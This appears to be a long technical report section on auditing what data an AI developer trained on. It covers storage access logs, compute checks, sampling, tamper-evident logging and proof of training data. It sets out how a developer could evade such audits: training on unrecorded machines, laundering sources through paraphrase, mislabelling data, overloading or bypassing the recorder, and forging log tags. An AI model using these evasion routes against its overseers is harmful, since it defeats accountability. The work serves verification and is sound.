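The number of bytes per token depends on how the developer stored the data. In *Datasets and Data loading*, the guide to OLMo-core, the software that trained Olmo 3, each token is a four-byte number. According to MaxText's documentation, the Allen Institute's published files contain only these numbers, so dividing a file's size in bytes by four gives its token count.

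Other software uses two bytes per token, which can represent 65,536 different tokens. The training software in Kempner Institute's *Memory-mapped dataset* accepts both formats. For raw files without a header, it assumes four bytes per token if the file's size is a multiple of four. A two-byte file with an even number of tokens also meets this condition, so an auditor who applied the rule to it would get half the true token count. The auditor should get the format from the developer and confirm it by decoding a passage.

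Companion files can also double the volume. Metis has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so each token of its text fits in two bytes. But each shard came with a second file that held another two-byte number for every token, for an experimental memory component. An auditor who did not know about these files could find twice the expected number of bytes and suspect a hidden dataset.

The estimate then needs several corrections:

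- **Caches.** When using the storage service's log, the auditor has to subtract repeated reads from a local copy.
- **Restarts.** The auditor has to add the batches that the program rereads after a crash. In MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)*, a random seed, the share of the data and the step number determine what the program reads. An auditor with these details can work out which sequences each step should have read, and which ones a restart repeated.
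- **Padding.** Programs often fill short sequences with meaningless padding tokens. OLMo-core does not store them in its data files, so they add to the tokens processed but not to the bytes read.
- **Unused text.** MaxText drops the tokens at the end of a file that don't fill a whole sequence. By default, its Olmo pipeline also ignores the training error on very repetitive sequences, so the program reads this text but the model learns nothing from it.

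Apart from caches, most of these corrections are small in an honest run.

### What volume can reveal

A hypothetical model with 32 billion parameters (weights) trains on 6 trillion tokens in one pass, at four bytes per token. Its full checkpoint takes 14 bytes per parameter, made up of a two-byte working copy of the weight, a more precise four-byte copy, and two four-byte numbers for the optimizer.

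The table repeats the calculation for the larger Olmo 3 model, using the 5.5 trillion tokens that Ettinger and colleagues report for its pretraining. Both columns use the same assumed checkpoint size.

| Quantity | Hypothetical model | Olmo 3 32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text read | 24 TB | 22 TB |
| One full checkpoint | 0.45 TB | 0.45 TB |
| Number of checkpoints equal in size to all the text | About 54 | About 49 |
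| 1% of the text | 0.24 TB | 0.22 TB |

Reads and writes need separate totals. If the hypothetical run saves 54 checkpoints, it writes as much data as it reads, and adding the two gives 48 terabytes. An undeclared 1 percent of text would change that total by only half the size of a checkpoint, so one extra save would hide it.

Counting reads apart from writes is not enough, though, because a program also reads checkpoints when it restarts. A single restart reads at least 0.45 terabytes, nearly twice the undeclared 1 percent. It could read far more if each copy of the model loaded its own full checkpoint. Olmo 3 32B ran as 16 copies in pretraining, so one restart would then have read about 7 terabytes, a third as much as all the text. The auditor should count checkpoint files, training shards and everything else separately.

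Rereading text after crashes also increases the recorded total. Olmo 3 32B was trained with batches of 8,388,608 tokens, or about 34 megabytes. A crash 500 steps after a checkpoint would make the program reread 17 gigabytes, and 20 such crashes would add 0.34 terabytes. Without a record of the restarts, the auditor could not distinguish this repeated reading from the reading of undeclared text.

A one-megabyte test set is one part in 24 million of the hypothetical model's text, so measuring volume will not reveal it. Real datasets can be even smaller. In *Apertus 1.5*, one dataset supplied 8,100 tokens, about 32 kilobytes, to a long-context phase, while the largest source supplied 39 billion tokens. *Benchmarking Storage Systems for Machine Learning Workloads Using NIO Bench* found a similar imbalance among files. The largest tenth accounted for over 90 percent of the bytes transferred, and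 the bottom 70 percent for almost none. An auditor looking for test questions cannot ignore those small files, although an engineer looking for slow storage can.

Auditors can use the volume of data read to test a claim about trillions of tokens, or to show that a program read a large dataset twice when the developer declared one pass, but not to support a claim that the developer left out a particular book.

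### A total that matches for the wrong reason

The auditor should compare volumes file by file, because a matching total can hide undeclared data. Training of the larger Olmo 3 model stopped before the end of its 5.93-trillion-token mix, leaving about 1.7 terabytes of declared text unread. If the program had also read the same amount from an undeclared source, the total would have matched the size of the mix.

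In later stages, by contrast, the recorded reads can exceed the size of the declared mix. The next stage, midtraining, had two parallel runs that each used 100 billion tokens, so the record should show about 0.8 terabytes of reads for a 0.4-terabyte mix. Both runs contributed to the final model, so discarding one as a repeat would be wrong.

In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the team tried four learning rates (how strongly each step changes the weights) in parallel. If each trial read the full dataset once, the cluster read it four times, but a model from one trial was trained on it only once. The auditor therefore has to assign reads to runs before comparing them with a claim about one model.

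"One pass" needs a definition too. The Olmo 3 mix contains repeated documents, so a program that reads the mix once can train on the same document up to seven times. If the developer claims that no document appears more than once, the auditor has to look for duplicates inside the shards as well as repeated reads of the shards.

### Checking the total against computing time

Training on more text takes more computation, which gives the auditor a check that doesn't depend on storage records. A common approximation is:

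training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the program uses about two arithmetic operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the weights. Training the hypothetical model therefore takes about 1.15 × 10²⁴ operations. If the auditor estimates that the chips performed 5 percent more than this, the surplus is enough to train on another 0.3 trillion tokens, or 1.2 terabytes of text.

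The surplus may not be real, because nobody counts the operations directly in an ordinary cluster. The auditor estimates the number by multiplying chip time by the chips' maximum speed and by the share of that speed the program achieved. If the auditor assumes a share of 40 percent and the true share is 38 percent, the estimate is about 5 percent too high, and correcting it removes the surplus. A later section covers physical ways to measure chip activity.

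Olmo 3 illustrates how large the uncertainty can be. Ettinger and colleagues report that pretraining the larger model took about 9.5 days on 512 H100 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024, or 40,704 GPU-days. They also report a speed of 1,960 tokens per second per GPU. At that speed, the cluster could have processed 6.9 trillion tokens, 1.4 trillion more than the team declares.

The difference has good explanations. The 44.5 days include restarts after crashes and other engineering problems, and the reported speed comes from the end of the stage, after any improvements the team made along the way. But an auditor with only these figures could not rule out training on another trillion tokens. Logs of the speed at each step and the time lost to each crash would narrow the gap considerably.

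The formula also introduces some error. It implies that the chips ran at about 38 percent of an H100's maximum speed, while Ettinger and colleagues report 41 percent. The difference probably comes from operations that the formula leaves out, such as those that relate each token to earlier ones. The formula's figure is about 7 percent lower than the reported one, which is a larger gap than the 5 percent surplus in the example.

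For some models, the auditor must also decide which parameters to count. The larger Metis model stores 10.2 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. Vollmer counts 2.36 billion active parameters per token, including a second pass through the same layers. An auditor who used the stored total would overestimate the number of operations more than fourfold.

An auditor can avoid underestimating how much data a developer's chips could have processed by assuming that they ran perfectly. Shavit makes this conservative assumption when calculating how many chips an inspector should check for a forbidden training run. For Olmo 3's pretraining, it gives an upper limit of about 18 trillion tokens, over three times the declared number. This limit is too loose to detect undeclared data, but it would disprove a claim to have trained the same model on 30 trillion tokens with those chips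 in that time, whatever the storage log showed.

Scher and Thiergart describe a similar argument for a whole data centre. The owner keeps a registry of what the chips did, inspectors verify the entries, and the owner then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this argument non-trivial for most methods of classifying what chips are doing. It is even harder to make for claims about data, because a violation may need almost no chip time. At Olmo 3's speed, a single H100 could train on sixty documents of 1,000 tokens each in about half a minute.

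Future hardware might connect operations and data more directly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor that attaches a "receipt" to each intermediate result of training, recording how much computation and data went into it. Adding up the receipts back to the model's random starting weights would give totals for that model alone rather than for the whole cluster. The receipts could also contain hashes of the data. The design needs detailed tracking to avoid counting the same work twice. Its simplest way to show that a developer excluded certain data is to verify that all the data used came from known, audited datasets.

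### Sampling the contents

A shard can match its hash in the manifest and still differ from its description there. Reading 24 terabytes of text is impractical for people, and having a program judge each passage is expensive. The auditor can instead draw recorded items at random, obtain the corresponding data, confirm the hashes, and compare the contents with the developer's description.

Suppose a fraction p of the items is misreported. One random check misses the problem with probability 1 − p, and k independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability of finding at least one misreported item is therefore:

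1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks have about a 96 percent chance of detecting misreporting if 0.1 percent of the records are misreported. The size of the dataset doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than the sample. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a problem that affects a fraction p of the records, the auditor needs roughly 3/p checks, or about 300 if p is 1 percent.

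How the auditor draws the sample matters more than how much text it contains. Suppose the hypothetical dataset has 1,100 shards of about 22 gigabytes each, and 11 of them are entirely misdescribed. An auditor who picks ten shards at random and reads all 220 gigabytes has only about a 10 percent chance of including a misdescribed one. If the auditor instead draws 300 sequences of 4,096 tokens at random from across the whole dataset, the sample is only 5 megabytes of text but has a 95 percent chance of including some from a misdescribed shard.

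Sampling fails when the misreported items are very rare. An auditor would need to check nearly 800 million document-sized passages to have a 95 percent chance of finding one of sixty documents in the Apertus shards. Searching the entire dataset is more practical in such cases. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that allows exact queries about whether a run included or excluded particular data. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models.

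The formula also holds only if the auditor recognizes every misreported item checked. If the auditor recognizes each one with probability r, the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − rp)ᵏ. In OpenMined's trial, the keyword search for influenza found 57 percent of the relevant documents. If checks recognized misreported items at that rate, and 0.1 percent of items were misreported, 3,200 checks would have only an 84 percent chance of finding one.

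Shavit's calculation for chip inspections includes a similar allowance. A chip that took part in a forbidden run is useful evidence only if it saved a snapshot of the weights. If a fraction q of the chips took part, each saved an average of f snapshots per day, and the inspection period lasts T days, then s inspections all miss with probability:

(1 − q(1 − e^(−fT)))ˢ

If each chip has a snapshot taken every ten days on average, about 5 percent of the participating chips would have none in a 30-day period. Small violations take many samples to find, whether the auditor samples chips or text. Shavit estimates that an inspector needs about 24,300 inspections a year for a 90 percent chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3's among 100,000 chips, but only 60 for a run 400 times larger.

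The auditor cannot select an item that the recorder never captured, so checking more items does not make up for an incomplete list, and the 96 percent confidence applies only to the recorded data. The developer also must not influence which items the auditor picks, or learn which ones were picked before the auditor has the items' hashes.

Finally, the auditor has to choose whether to sample by file or by bytes read. If each file has an equal chance of selection, a tiny settings file is as likely to come up as a 22-gigabyte shard. Sampling in proportion to bytes read gives more weight to sources that are large or read repeatedly. This suits a claim about how much of the training text came from licensed sources, but it makes a small forbidden file even less likely to appear. To test a claim that certain data was excluded, the auditor should check all the small, unexplained files and sample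 randomly only from the large shards.

### Counting data that the model generates

In reinforcement learning, the model writes most of the training text during the run, but these comparisons mostly assume that the text was in storage before the run began. For example, 100,000 prompts of 200 tokens each take up 80 megabytes at four bytes per token. If the model writes eight answers of 10,000 tokens to each prompt, it produces 8 billion tokens, or 32 gigabytes, which is 400 times as much as the program read from storage.

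After the first Olmo 3 release, the team continued one such reinforcement learning run for 21 days on 224 GPUs, using about 12 percent as much GPU time as pretraining. An auditor who judged training activity by reads from storage might have thought the cluster was nearly idle.

The auditor should count data in the queue between the copies of the model that write answers and the program that learns from them. The record should include:

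- which prompts the run used, and how often;
- how many tokens each version of the model generated;
- how many tokens the training program used, including repeats;
- how many tokens the run discarded or left in the queue;
- the scores, and the program or outside service that supplied them.

Once the auditor has allowed for repeats, the number of generated tokens should equal the number that the training program used, discarded or had left over. If the training program used more tokens than the model copies produced, the extra tokens came from somewhere else. To detect a substitution that leaves the total unchanged, the auditor can compare a hash of each answer taken when a model copy sends it with one taken when the training program receives it.

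Computing time is a poor check at this stage. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the program trains on every answer once, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. But in Olmo 3's larger run, 20 of the 28 machines generated answers, because generating text one token at a time uses chips inefficiently. An auditor who applied the pretraining formula to all 28 machines would greatly overestimate the amount of training.

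Since 32 gigabytes is small compared with a single checkpoint, the simplest solution is to save every answer along with its prompt, score and model version. If the answers contain private material, the developer can give the auditor hashes instead, as long as it keeps the originals until the audit ends.

Developers also generate data ahead of time and store it in ordinary shards. Ettinger and colleagues label the sources of at least 48 billion of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining mix as synthetic. The auditor can match and count these shards, but their hashes do not show where the content came from. One source in the Olmo 3 mix, "Reddit To Flashcards", supplied 5.9 billion tokens of questions and answers. A developer with a similar dataset might truthfully say that its shards contained no original Reddit posts, even though the model learned from material based on them.

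For synthetic data, the manifest should list the model that generated it, the instructions the model was given, and the source text, with hashes for each file. An auditor can then use the access record to confirm that the generating program read the declared sources and no others. If the developer used another company's model, the record can show the requests and the answers, but not the data that model was trained on.

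## How a developer could falsify the record, and what protects it

Comparing an access record with a manifest works if any errors in them are accidental. A developer who wants to mislead the auditor can interfere before the data reaches the recorder, while the recorder is running, or after it has written the log. Baker and colleagues point out that a state hiding a violation will choose the route where detection is least likely, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance that the weakest check catches it. The same applies to a company, so a very secure log is of little use if nobody has checked which machines exist.

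### Training on unrecorded machines

A developer can most directly keep forbidden data out of the record by processing it on machines that aren't recorded. The log from the recorded machines is then accurate but omits that processing. The incentive to do this is strongest when the data is valuable and the developer has made a strict claim, such as "no customer conversations".

Unrecorded work still needs chips, electricity and staff, and the developer usually has to bring its product back to the main cluster. If a developer fine-tunes a model elsewhere and returns the weights, for example, the record will contain a checkpoint that no recorded program produced.

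The main countermeasure is an inventory of machines. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain for chips is narrow and several sites can train one model together. Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips, and install cameras to check that none leave. This requires no new technology, but the owner has to let the inspectors in. Baker and colleagues also propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, and checking buildings for hidden rooms during construction, as nuclear inspectors do.

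These proposals are for agreements between states. An auditor working with one company has no power over chip makers, and the company may rent machines from several clouds. Purchase records and cloud bills can partly make up for this. Baker and colleagues treat such financial checks as a supplement because a company can forge documents.

A developer could also run undeclared work on declared machines. To detect this, Baker and colleagues propose sensors that measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. They describe three signs of hidden work: declared jobs run more slowly than they should, the chips use more power than those jobs need, or the detailed pattern of measurements does not match those jobs. The auditor has to estimate independently how fast a declared program could run, because a developer could claim that the program is slow and use the spare capacity for other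 work.

These measurements can reveal a second pretraining run, but not a small training run. If they are accurate to 5 percent on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, the number used for most of Olmo 3's pretraining, the margin of error equals the work of about 51 GPUs. At Olmo 3's speed, 51 GPUs could process about 300 billion tokens in 35 days. Fine-tuning a model of Olmo 3's size on 1 billion tokens would occupy eight GPUs for about 18 hours. Scher and Thiergart also expect that inspectors would find it hard to tell from power use what chips are doing when the owner is trying to deceive them. They think it could become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could measure known workloads first.

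### Changing the data before recording starts

A recorder captures a file as it arrives, but not how it was made. A developer could have a forbidden source rewritten elsewhere and bring it in as a paraphrase, as synthetic questions and answers, or as another model's output. The new files' hashes would not match the original's, and the manifest could list their names and sizes correctly without revealing the source. A developer has the most reason to do this when it needs a source's information but not its wording, since a model can learn most of the same facts from a paraphrased textbook.

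The usual sign of rewriting is a dataset with no recorded origin. If the rewriting happened on recorded machines, the log shows a program that read the source and wrote the new files. If it happened elsewhere, the log shows a large dataset arriving with no record of how it was made, and there may also be a bill from a model provider or data supplier.

The computing time needed to rewrite data does not protect against falsification, because it is small compared with the time needed for training. Rewriting 1 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, counting two per parameter for each token read and two for each token written. Training the hypothetical 32-billion-parameter model discussed earlier takes about 36,000 times as many.

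The auditor should therefore start the record at the point where data enters the company, ask for the origin of every dataset, and treat any dataset without a documented origin as unexplained. For purchased data, the auditor can ask for the supplier's records, but these eventually lead back to a company that nobody audits. Searching for unusual errors, invented names or rare examples can also help, because they sometimes survive rewriting. However, two texts may share facts because they describe the same event, so a resemblance justifies further questions but doesn't prove copying.

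A developer's claim to have used "no text from the archive" could be literally true even if the model was trained on a paraphrase of the archive, as with the flashcards made from Reddit posts. The claim therefore also has to cover derived material.

### Giving data a false label

Mislabelling data is probably the easiest way to falsify the record, because the developer does not have to evade the recorder. It could list customer conversations as licensed dialogues, or test questions as practice exercises, and the hashes and sizes in the manifest would still match the recorded files.

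A false record of where data came from can contradict the data itself or the supplier's paperwork. For example, a collection delivered in March cannot contain messages written that June, and a supplier that delivered 2 million documents cannot be the source of 3 million. The auditor should get counts and hashes directly from the supplier, since the developer could alter its own copies of the delivery records.

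An auditor who checks random samples of the content can find large mislabelled datasets but will usually miss a few dozen mislabelled documents. Some labels are also ambiguous. "Synthetic" might describe a text that a model invented or a customer's message that a model lightly edited. A wrong label alone does not show intent, but if all the mistakes make the developer's claims look better, the auditor has more reason to suspect fraud.

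### Showing the auditor one run among many

A developer could train one version of a model with forbidden data and another without it, show the auditor the record of the clean run, and release the other model. The record would be accurate, but it would describe the wrong model. This deception is easy to hide because developers routinely train many versions for legitimate reasons, as the Olmo 3 team did to choose its data mix.

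An extra run that the developer did not mention still uses chip time, writes checkpoints and reads data. To catch these traces, the auditor should record activity across the whole cluster, not only the run that the developer nominates. The developer should also register each run before it starts, with its purpose and manifest. Registering runs afterwards is much weaker, because by then the developer knows which ones look clean.

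A registered purpose can be false, so the auditor should ask whether it is plausible. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that claims to have used $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. Even an accurate register does not show which run produced the released model, so the auditor also needs evidence about the weights.

### Making the recorder lose events

If a recorder loses events under heavy load, a dishonest developer can pass off a deliberate gap as a technical fault. Mao and colleagues warn that any ordinary user of a machine can cause such an overload, with activity that can easily pass for harmless. The overload tends to leave a high count of dropped events and a burst of activity with no clear purpose. Any test reads the auditor made during that time will also be missing from the record.

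Mao and colleagues' scheduler prevented the losses in their tests, but they do not claim a formal guarantee. They also assume that nobody tampers with the kernel, but a developer with administrator rights could. The NoDrop system prevents losses by making the program that produces events use its own processor time to store them. However, Mao and colleagues report that NoDrop needs particular Intel hardware and can freeze or crash common versions of Linux. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) also found that NoDrop's overhead was on average over ten times that of the paper's own recorder, Nitro.

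A simpler countermeasure is for the audit agreement to state that any period with more than a certain number of dropped events counts as unrecorded, whatever the cause. This removes the developer's incentive to create gaps in the record.

### Altering or withholding the log

Some developers may record everything honestly and discover months later that the log contradicts a public claim. They may then be tempted to delete a few lines, or to withhold a whole month and blame a failed disk. A tamper-evident log is meant to make both detectable.

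The simplest protection chains the log entries together. The recorder computes a hash from each entry and the previous hash, so a change to entry 500 changes every hash from there on. But anyone who can rewrite the entries can also recompute the hashes, so the auditor needs a copy of a recent hash, or the recorder needs a secret that the person rewriting the log does not have.

Nitro uses a secret that changes after every entry. It runs inside the kernel as a set of eBPF programs and works as follows:

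1. Before recording starts, the auditor chooses two random numbers, a key and a state. The auditor keeps a copy and places both in the recorder's memory.
2. When an event occurs, the recorder uses the key to compute a tag for the entry. A tag is like a hash, but nobody can compute it without the key. The recorder combines it with a running tag for the whole log.
3. The recorder computes a new key and state from the old state, then overwrites the old ones. Nobody can work backwards from the new values.
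4. From time to time, the recorder saves an encrypted copy of the running tag with the log.
5. The machine regularly sends its log to another machine that the auditor trusts. Starting from the original key and state, the auditor repeats the calculation on the entries and compares the result with the running tag.

The running tag after entry *i* is:

Tᵢ = Tᵢ₋₁ ⊕ G(Kᵢ, Mᵢ)

Here Mᵢ is the entry, Kᵢ is its key, and G is the function that computes the tag. The operation ⊕ combines two bit strings, giving a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they agree.

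Suppose an intruder takes over the machine after entry 1,000 and wants to change entry 500. The memory holds only the key for entry 1,001, and without the key for entry 500, the intruder cannot work out what the running tag should be after the change. Zhao and colleagues prove that an undetected change would require breaking the underlying cryptography or guessing a tag. Nitro's tags have 64 bits, so a guess has about a one in 2⁶⁴ chance of being correct.

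The encrypted copies fix a weakness in an earlier system, KennyLoggings, which saved its tags unencrypted. An intruder could delete the latest entries and restore an old tag that matched the rest. Another system, QuickLog2, saved no intermediate tags, so one altered entry made the whole log fail the check without showing which one. With Nitro, the auditor can find the last saved tag that still matches and trust the entries before it, so the spring's entries remain usable even if someone alters one from November.

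### Performance under load

Tamper-evident logging is useful for a training cluster only if it can keep up with the events it records. Nitro shortens log entries to an average of 24 bytes in a simulated mail server, compared with 850 bytes for Linux's own audit system. It also gives each processor core its own key and running tag so that cores don't have to wait for one another. Zhao and colleagues report improvements of 10 to 25 times over existing systems in stress tests, and of 2 to 10 times with everyday programs such as a web browser.

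They also measured how much log data each recorder lost in seven stress tests on a 36-core virtual machine:

| Recorder | Tamper-evident | Log data lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31–98% |
| eAudit with Nitro's tags added | Yes | 10–52% |
| eAudit | No | 0–4.9% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0–2.2% |

Adding the tags to eAudit without redesigning it also multiplied its overhead by about 5.8. Even Nitro's small losses could complicate an audit. If the recorder lost an entry after adding it to the running tag, the auditor's check would fail just as if someone had deleted the entry. The recorder's count of dropped events would help the auditor judge whether the entry was lost or deleted.

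A faster variant, Nitro-R, drops repeated entries before tagging them. In the stress tests, this removed about 88 percent of redundant entries. Zhao and colleagues suggest using it where complete logs matter less. They mention repeated file reads among the entries it removes, so an auditor who wants to know how many times a program read a shard should use the ordinary version.

Zhao and colleagues also tested Nitro against two known attacks, 20 times each. Nitro detected the altered log every time and correctly identified the unmodified entries.

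None of this stops someone from wiping the disk, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The log would survive if it were also kept on a separate device that accepts new entries but cannot overwrite old ones, or if copies were frequently sent to the auditor. If the full log is too sensitive to leave the site, the machines could send only their encrypted tags. A thousand machines with 36 cores each would together send about 288 kilobytes a minute. The auditor could use these tags to reject a forged replacement for a wiped log, but not to rebuild the original.

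### Valid tags on false entries

Nitro's security proof assumes that an intruder gains full control of the machine only after the recorder has logged the break-in. A developer has full control from the start, so it could read the recorder's key and state from the machine's memory before any logging begins and later compute valid tags for any log. Nitro would still protect an honest developer's log from an outside hacker, but protecting a log from the developer requires someone else to control the recorder and its secrets.

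Even if those secrets are safe, the tags prove only that nobody changed the entries after the recorder wrote them, not that the entries were true or complete. If a developer puts customer conversations in a file called "licensed-news", the recorder will log and tag that name. If a second cluster has no recorder, the record will be missing everything that cluster reads and writes.

Nitro records 68 system calls, including those that open, read and map files, but not the one that submits io_uring requests. A program that read its data through io_uring could therefore leave a valid log with those reads missing. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* also reports that a program can make a recorder attached to system calls log a different file name from the one the kernel opens, and that recorders attached to the kernel's security checks resist this better. Most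 of the 13 recording tools it classified could not guarantee that their events were accurate and available. An auditor should therefore test what a recorder captures before relying on its tags.

### Who controls the recorder

If the developer's administrators can stop, replace or reconfigure the recorder, the log amounts to the developer's own account. It is better for the auditor to supply the recorder, hold its secrets and approve every change to its settings, while the developer can inspect the code and see what data leaves the site. Attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about which software it ran, can help confirm that the agreed recorder was running.

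A separate device is easier to keep out of the developer's control than software on the developer's machines, but the developer has to trust the device. Baker and colleagues warn that a monitoring device could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. They suggest that both sides use the same simple, open design, and that the monitored side scan the devices and take a random sample apart. The monitored side could also limit what the devices send, often by keeping them off the internet. The inspecting side would use suppliers it trusts, seal the devices in cases that show whether they have been opened, and regularly inspect a random sample of the seals.

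Baker and colleagues developed these measures for rival states and consider them challenging. A company and its auditor could probably manage with less, for example by having an outside security firm review the recorder and build it from the published code. But if the auditor only receives log files from the developer each month, even the most elaborate tags add little protection.

### Checks without notice

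A developer who knows when the auditor will visit can hide discrepancies beforehand. On an unannounced visit, the auditor can compare the machines in the building with the inventory, check whether a running job appears in the register, or read a test file and check whether the log records the read.

The value of such visits depends on how long the deception lasts. If the auditor makes *n* visits a year at random times, the chance that at least one falls during an activity lasting *d* days is:

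1 − (1 − d/365)ⁿ

If an auditor makes 12 visits, the chance that at least one falls during an undeclared 35-day run is about 70 percent. For the 18-hour fine-tuning run described above, it is only 2.4 percent. Both figures assume that the auditor would recognize the run on arrival and that the developer could not delay the auditor's entry while someone shut the run down. To catch short runs, the auditor has to rely on continuous recording.

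The auditor may also want to keep some checks secret. Baker and colleagues see a trade-off in publishing a method, because both experts and violators can then find its flaws. They suggest publishing some methods and keeping others confidential. In a data audit, the recorder's code could be public while the times and places of test reads stay secret.

An unannounced check can also find something odd but innocent, such as a server that an engineer forgot to list. For unclear findings, Baker and colleagues propose gradual steps, starting with a request for an explanation, then a focused investigation, and eventually a demand to pause the machines. If both sides agreed on these steps in advance, they would not have to argue about them after an unclear finding.

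### Interviews and whistleblowers

People can reveal deceptions that no recorder would catch. An engineer may know that a dataset labelled as licensed came from customers, or that a supplier's synthetic text was paraphrased from a banned source. Large projects also involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, and these lists probably omit many others, such as data-centre workers.

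Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, because employees can't report a false claim unless they know what the company has claimed. This would be especially useful for data claims, because an engineer who prepares customer conversations for training may not know that someone promised an auditor the training data contained none. They also recommend anonymous reporting channels, financial rewards, and regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, which would make it hard for an employer to suppress reports.

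Interviews can expose a deception even if nobody intends to report it. If two engineers describe the origin of a dataset differently, the auditor can look into the discrepancy. Limiting questions to an agreed subject protects unrelated secrets. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but they do not recommend developing them, because the detectors could be abused.

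Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for many kinds of claims. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because a violator could involve only a small group of carefully chosen people. This is a particular problem for data claims, since two or three people might be enough to mislabel a dataset, while building a secret data centre takes many workers.

There may also be fewer potential witnesses as AI systems take over engineering work. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers might be required to train these systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove this behaviour, but the people who removed it could become whistleblowers.

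### What protection costs an honest developer

Honest developers bear most of these burdens too. Processor time is probably the smallest, at least for language-model training. Nitro also needs little memory, about 65 megabytes in the kernel and 345 megabytes outside it.

Stability is a bigger concern. Machines running QuickLog2 frequently crashed in Zhao and colleagues' heaviest tests. In a large training run, a crash on one machine can stop all the others. According to the kernel telemetry study, a badly written kernel module can crash a machine or corrupt its memory, and eBPF is safer. Even so, major kernel updates can require changes to the recorder, and a developer may have to choose between installing an urgent security fix and keeping the record complete.

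The recorder is also a security risk because it needs high privileges on every machine. If hackers took over the system that installs and updates it, they might reach the machines that hold the model's weights. Competitors would value the log, so an auditor who collects logs from several developers would be an attractive target.

The developer and auditor can reduce these risks by using a recorder that accepts no remote commands, sends data in only one direction, and installs updates only when both approve. They can also replace file names with codes and let the auditor look up only the names of files under investigation. Each restriction also makes the auditor's work harder. For example, the developer can delay fixing a gap in the recorder's coverage by withholding approval for an update.

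## Linking the recorded data to the finished model

An access record can show that a training program read a file, but not that the file influenced the model the developer released. The program may have read a batch and then skipped the model update, or left some of the text out of the loss calculation, as MaxText does with very repetitive sequences. The released model may also have come from a different run than the one the auditor watched.

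If the developer publishes the weights, the auditor can hash the last recorded checkpoint and compare it with the published file. Developers often convert weights to a smaller number format before release, which changes the hash, so the auditor may have to repeat the conversion. A model that customers can reach only over the internet is harder to check. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a service could serve a cheaper model than the one it advertises.

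Even a perfect match doesn't show how the weights in that last checkpoint were produced. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) named this problem "proof of training data" in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The term covers any protocol that lets a Prover (here the developer) convince a Verifier (the auditor) that a certain dataset produced a certain set of weights.

### The training transcript

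The idea grew out of proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 for settling who owns a model. Someone who had trained the weights could produce the checkpoints saved during training, and a judge could check them by repeating the training between a few. Proof of learning only has to defeat cheaters who use less computation than the original run. A developer hiding forbidden data might be willing to use much more, so Choi and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which no feasible amount of computation should produce a convincing fake.

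The Prover hands over a training transcript like the one in Shavit's scheme. The Verifier must establish that training on the listed data leads from each checkpoint to the next, and that the Prover could not have found a different dataset that leads to the same final weights. Without the second condition, the Prover could easily cheat by claiming that training started from the finished weights and attaching any clean dataset.

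### A data order that depends on the data

Researchers had already found subtler ways to fake a transcript. A cheat can choose supposedly random starting weights that are already close to the target. They can also construct or reorder training examples so that each update moves the weights in the desired direction.

To prevent both, Choi and colleagues make the developer derive its random seed from the dataset itself:

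s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, H is a hash function, ∘ joins values end to end, and r is a number the developer picks to allow several experiments on the same data. The seed s determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one letter in one document produces a different seed and an unrelated order.

Suppose a developer trains on customer conversations and later replaces them in the transcript with licensed dialogues. The new dataset produces a different training order, which no longer matches the saved checkpoints. The developer also cannot craft a document that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, because it has to fix the dataset before it knows what the weights will be when training reaches that document. The Verifier can recompute the shuffle seed from hashes alone. The same shuffle also sets aside some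 examples as a validation set, on which the model never trains.

The argument that nobody can find a second matching set of starting weights is informal. It fails for simple linear models, where every starting point leads to nearly the same result, and it depends on an assumption about large networks that Choi and colleagues leave for others to analyse. The method allows data to arrive in stages, as long as each stage is large and gets its own seed, so it could probably handle separate pretraining and midtraining datasets.

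### The memorization test

To check that a checkpoint fits the declared order, the Verifier uses the fact that a model does unusually well on text it has just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this by comparing the model's error on a training example with its average error on the validation set:

M(d, W) = average of L(d′, W) over validation examples d′ − L(d, W)

L is the error (or loss), d is the training example and W is the checkpoint. If the average validation error is 3.2 and the error on d is 3.0, then M is 0.2. The Verifier also calculates how much M rose during one segment, the stretch of training between two checkpoints:

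ΔM = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

In honest runs, average memorization of a segment's data was highest at the checkpoint right after that segment and then faded. To test the order, the Verifier takes the median ΔM for the whole dataset and counts how many examples from the declared segment exceed it. If the order is wrong, about half should exceed it. If 600 out of 1,000 do, chance would produce a count that high less than once in a billion times.

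A variant of the test checks for data that the developer claims to have used but skipped. The Verifier finds the value of ΔM that 10 percent of validation examples fall below. Skipped examples should behave like validation examples, so about 10 percent of them should fall below it too. If only 4 percent of the declared segment falls below it, the developer can have skipped at most about 40 percent of the segment. An access record can't reveal this kind of cheating, because a program can read every file and still train on only some of them.

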